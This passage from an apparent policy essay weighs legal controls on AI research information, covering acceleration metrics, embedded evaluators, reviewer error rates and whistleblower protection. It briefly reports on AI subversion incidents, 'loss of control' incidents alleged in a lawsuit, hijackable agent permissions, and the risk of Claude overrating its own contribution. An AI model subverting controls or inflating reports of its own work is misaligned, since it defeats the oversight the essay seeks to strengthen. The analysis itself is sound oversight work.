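Officials also have few other ways to learn how fast AI research is moving. Developers use their newest systems internally first, so Chan and colleagues think substantial automation could happen without outsiders noticing. They want policymakers to consider requiring developers to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. Anthropic wrote that "the public needs more information" while the world considers whether to slow frontier development.

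The public needs some detail as well as a headline, because figures for the same company can give very different impressions:

| Published figure for Anthropic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 26 per cent | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| 1.7 times | Speed-up reported with the Haiku 5.5 model |
| 1.9 times (likely range 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in test scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
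| About 2 times (possible range 1.3 to 3) | METR's estimate of the overall speed-up on well-defined tasks |
| Up to 12 times | Employees' own estimates of how much faster they worked |

Most of these figures appear in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which also explains why they differ. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR regarded the employees' estimates as very weak evidence, partly because one person can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much. Without these explanations, readers could choose whichever number supported what they already believed.

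Outsiders also need to know how a company produced its figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If Claude rated its own contribution too generously, the 26 per cent figure would be too high, and nobody could check this from the percentage alone.

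Companies can also summarise uncertain results selectively. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and described a larger speed-up as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

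Secrecy also makes independent findings harder to check. McCandlish accepted that the redactions had this effect but thought they were right. According to Infobae, METR itself thinks the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. This is a considerable drawback because researchers at both organisations were, as METR explained, very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

The case against controlling the figures is stronger. McCandlish was mainly concerned about the causes of the speed-up, and a company can withhold those while publishing the rate, the range of uncertainty and how it calculated them. METR partly took this approach in its assessment. It was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions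 hard to describe without revealing the redacted material, so a company will not always be able to separate the figures from their causes.

Those causes would usually fail the nuclear test too, for the same reason that the method that halves computing fails it. If Congress wanted to protect them from disclosure, it would have to name a harm that is in neither section 147 nor section 148. It could still exempt company-wide figures from the new rule, so that an agency could not gradually expand secrecy about methods to cover the speed of research.

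Some other proposed metrics would need closer examination. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests measuring what AI agents may do without human approval, starting with the computing power they can use for experiments. The total computing power would show how far a company had handed over research decisions, and it would fall outside the controlled category. The agency could probably control a list of each agent's permissions, because it might show an attacker which agent to hijack to reach the model weights.

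*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes to capital, and incidents of AI subversion. The figures on time and spending might interest a competitor, but they would fail the test used for nuclear information as clearly as the 26 per cent figure does. The number of subversion incidents would also be public, but the agency could withhold details of any weakness the company had not yet fixed.

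## Setting access rules and checks for an AI category

Under the illustrative harm test, an AI category would mostly contain security plans for model weights, unfixed faults, and dangerous test material. Outside evaluators, officials, and developers' staff need to read some of this, and many of those staff are not US citizens. If the access rules are too strict, fewer people will see the information than see it now.

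### Who needs access, and on what terms

The SGI rules check each reader's background, while the UCNI rules rely mainly on the reader's job. An AI category would need some of both:

| Group | Closer nuclear model | Suggested terms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' research staff | UCNI | Employment and need to know, regardless of citizenship |
| Staff who read security plans for model weights | SGI | A background check as well |
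| Outside evaluators and auditors | SGI | One government check that is valid at every developer, and an outside official to settle disputes |
| Federal and state officials | UCNI | Access by job, with a log of who has received each document |
| Congress | SGI | Access by right |
| Allied bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute | UCNI | A formal agreement between governments |

Researchers create much of the information that an AI category would cover. If the SGI rules applied to a controlled training method, its inventor would need a criminal history check before she could use her own notes. Foreign nationals, who may make up half of a developer's research staff, would wait longer for access because they would need extra checks. A rule that admitted only US citizens would exclude them from their own projects.

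Far fewer people need to see the security plan for the weights, so checking those people costs less. The check is also more useful, because the plan would most help an employee who wanted to steal the weights.

The UCNI model is faster for officials, but it needs a log of readers, which DOE does not require. State officials may also be in court against the company whose information they want. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the company had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The judge in such a case should decide whether the state needs to know, much as the presiding officer decides disputes over access to SGI in NRC hearings. A federal agency should not be able to settle the case by deciding that California has no need to know.

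The UK institute has tested American models before their release since at least 2024, when it examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its US counterpart (FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). US prosecutors would find it hard to punish a British official for a leak, so the agreement would have to commit the British government to protecting the information. It should also specify how the institute will answer requests under Britain's freedom of information law and what it may publish.

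### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

Outside evaluators are the hardest group to write access rules for, because developers currently decide what evaluators see. Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument. The attack happened during development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

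In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Amodei also wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted in The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

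Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Material on agreed claims about specific models and periods |
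| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Publication | No veto, but narrowly defined redactions that METR may publicly question | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo may explain but that OpenAI may not request just because a finding is unfavourable |

The Anthropic column comes from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The terms for Apollo come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and from the announcements quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

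Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, but so far only for METR. It also has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Apollo may have substantive conversations with OpenAI employees only if the company has approved those employees or Apollo involves the company first. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded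 evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### What the law could change for evaluators

The developers worry most that embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reported that the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Criminal penalties for leaks would reduce the need for such precautions, but only for information in the category. Most commercial secrets would fail the harm test, so developers would still want contracts to protect them.

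A legal right of access would probably help evaluators more. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator who could appeal a refusal to an official outside the company would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

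This official's role could be based on that of the presiding officer in an NRC hearing. For AI, the official should not recognize a need to know only for models about to be released, or evaluators would again get access too late.

The statute must also protect what evaluators publish. After reviewing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR did this work before the embedded-evaluator programme began.

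If acceleration metrics were controlled information, METR might have committed a crime by publishing those conclusions. The statute should therefore state that evaluators may publish their conclusions, disclose that a developer has made redactions, and explain how the redactions affect their findings.

In return, evaluators should meet a security standard. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending. An evaluator that works with five developers holds secrets from all of them, so it might be a better target for thieves than any one developer.

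Eligibility should also depend on independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The agency could make that a condition of access to controlled information.

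### What a reviewer system would demand

Someone also has to decide which documents belong in the category. If authors decided, as they do for SGI, large numbers of engineers would have to apply a legal test under threat of penalties, and many would mark a document whenever they were unsure.

UCNI's trained reviewers are a better precedent, but they are expensive. The agency would have to write guides for them and revise these as the technology changed, probably several times a year. The reviewers would have to understand both computer security and how developers train models, and developers would rather have such people do research. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each document, 10,000 documents would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of one person's working year.

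Much of a developer's work is also in chat messages and code, which no team of people could read in full. It would be more practical to review a document when it leaves the company, or when its author thinks it matches an entry in a guide.

Even good reviewers would mark many documents wrongly, because so few would qualify. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 documents, of which 200 belong in the category. Its reviewers correctly mark 95 per cent of those, or 190, but also wrongly mark 10 per cent of the other 9,800, or 980. As a result, 84 per cent of the 1,170 documents they mark do not belong in the category.

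Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help:

| Change | Rightly marked | Wrongly marked | Share of markings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 980 | 84% |
| Reviewers catch every qualifying document | 200 | 980 | 83% |
| Reviewers wrongly mark only 1% of the rest | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| A guide excludes 9,000 harmless documents before review | 190 | 80 | 30% |

Even if the reviewers caught all 200 qualifying documents, the share of wrong markings would hardly change. Almost all the errors come from the 9,800 harmless documents, so to lower that share, the reviewers have to get much better at leaving those unmarked.

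Careful reviewing doesn't reliably prevent false markings. If a guide lists "information about the security of AI systems", a careful reviewer will find some connection to security in many documents, and may mark more than a careless one would. If it lists "the amount of data that can leave a named data centre before an alarm sounds", both reviewers will usually agree, and authors can tell for themselves that most documents need no review. A narrow guide could reduce both the number of documents to review and the rate of false markings. With 1,000 documents to review and a false-marking rate of 1 per cent, only 8 of 198 markings (about 4 per cent) would be wrong.

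The agency would still have to test each guide on a sample of real documents before issuing it, because reviewers may read a rule more broadly than its author intended. A guide can also be so narrow that it misses dangerous documents.

### Checks against overuse

Each of the following six checks responds to a weakness in the nuclear categories.

DOE's ban on using UCNI to hide mistakes depends on proving what an official intended. An AI statute could avoid that problem by listing facts that nobody may restrict for any reason. These could include the date of an incident, the developer and model involved, how many AI agents took part, and the harm to people outside the company. The list should also include the number of incidents at each developer, so that the public would not have to learn it from a lawsuit.

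**Protection for whistleblowers.** DOE checks a UCNI marking a second time only when somebody requests the document, and outsiders may not know the document exists. Employees who know about it may be afraid to speak. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

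Existing law would only partly protect people who report AI dangers. California's SB 53 protects developers' employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but it does not mention outside evaluators. Congress does not seem to have passed an equivalent law for AI companies, although Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025. The AI statute should state that telling the agency, Congress, a state attorney general or an approved evaluator about a danger does not count as a leak.

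Federal employees have broader protection. They may reveal a serious danger even to the press, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some flights. The Supreme Court held that a ban in an agency's regulation did not count as a law for this purpose. Sections 147 and 148 require the agencies to prohibit disclosure by regulation or order, so a statute with the same structure might preserve the protection, but one that prohibited disclosure directly might remove it even if the drafter didn't intend to.

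Most SGI and UCNI markings have no expiry date. In an AI category, a marking could lapse automatically after two years unless a reviewer renewed it and gave a reason. Two years is only a suggestion, but it is long relative to how quickly training methods spread. A description of a software fault could lose its marking sooner, once every affected developer had fixed the fault.

DOE's quarterly reports do not give the number of marked documents. An AI agency could publish the number marked under each entry in its guides and have inspectors recheck a random sample. In the invented example, about 84 of every 100 documents sampled would be wrongly marked, so even a small audit would expose the problem. The inspectors should choose the documents themselves, because at some DOE sites local officials chose the files for inspection.

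Audits are much less effective at finding dangerous documents that reviewers have missed. The same reviewers would leave 10 qualifying documents among 8,830 unmarked ones, and a random sample of 100 would have only about a one in nine chance of including any of them. Inspectors would have to search where these documents were most likely to be, such as the security team's files.

DOE provides no appeal when it refuses someone limited access to UCNI, and a FOIA lawsuit is slow and leaves a technical question to a judge. The government already has an Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which hears some disputes over national security information. AI could have a similar panel outside the agency that marks the information, with its own technical staff and a deadline of perhaps 30 days. It could hear appeals from members of the public whose requests the agency had refused and from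 evaluators who thought a developer had redacted too much. The agency would learn from the panel's published decisions which guide entries were too broad.

Authorised committees of Congress can see Safeguards Information, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission no longer has to report on it every quarter, and a committee cannot ask for documents it does not know exist. An AI statute could require regular reports with no end date and entitle any member of the relevant committees to read a controlled document on request. Otherwise, members of the minority party would depend on the chairman to request documents, and the chairman might not want to embarrass the president.

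### Classification, contracts or no new control

Even with all these checks, the category would suit only some information, mainly information that would help a criminal but that many people without security clearances need to read. One example is a fault in software that several developers use. The developers, state officials and evaluators all need to know about it, and a thief could exploit it until the developers fix it.

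Narrow classification is better for information that could do grave harm and that few people need. If a model produced working instructions for making a dangerous virus during a government test, those instructions might qualify. An agency's file comparing the progress of five developers might also qualify if it showed a foreign government which one to steal from. The AI category would protect such information too weakly, which is how the National Research Council committee saw UCNI's protection.

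Classification would not solve the problem at the developers, though. Executive Order 13526, which governs national security information, lets officials classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. Even if Congress extended that power to developers' files, the foreign nationals on their staff could rarely get clearances.

Contracts work well when a developer is willing to share, only a few people will receive the information and a leak would mainly cause commercial harm. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models without needing a new law. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Nor was a new law needed for METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, for which METR read five passages that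 Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

A contract can also be more flexible than a criminal statute, since the parties can agree in advance what the evaluator may say about redactions. But it gives outsiders only what the developer agrees to, so contracts are least useful when a developer has something to hide. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An agency also cannot refuse a FOIA request just because it promised a company confidentiality.

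Acceleration metrics and most training methods would fail the harm test, so the best choice is to add no new controls for them. The same applies to some of the information that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish. The announcement says the company withholds information from the public because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, and mentions computing and training information as examples of the second kind. Under the harm test, only the danger from malicious actors would justify criminal penalties.

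It would also be better to have no new control than a category that Congress had not funded properly. If reviewers worked from vague guides and nobody audited them, the result could resemble the invented example, in which the developer withholds about five harmless documents for every one that needs protection.
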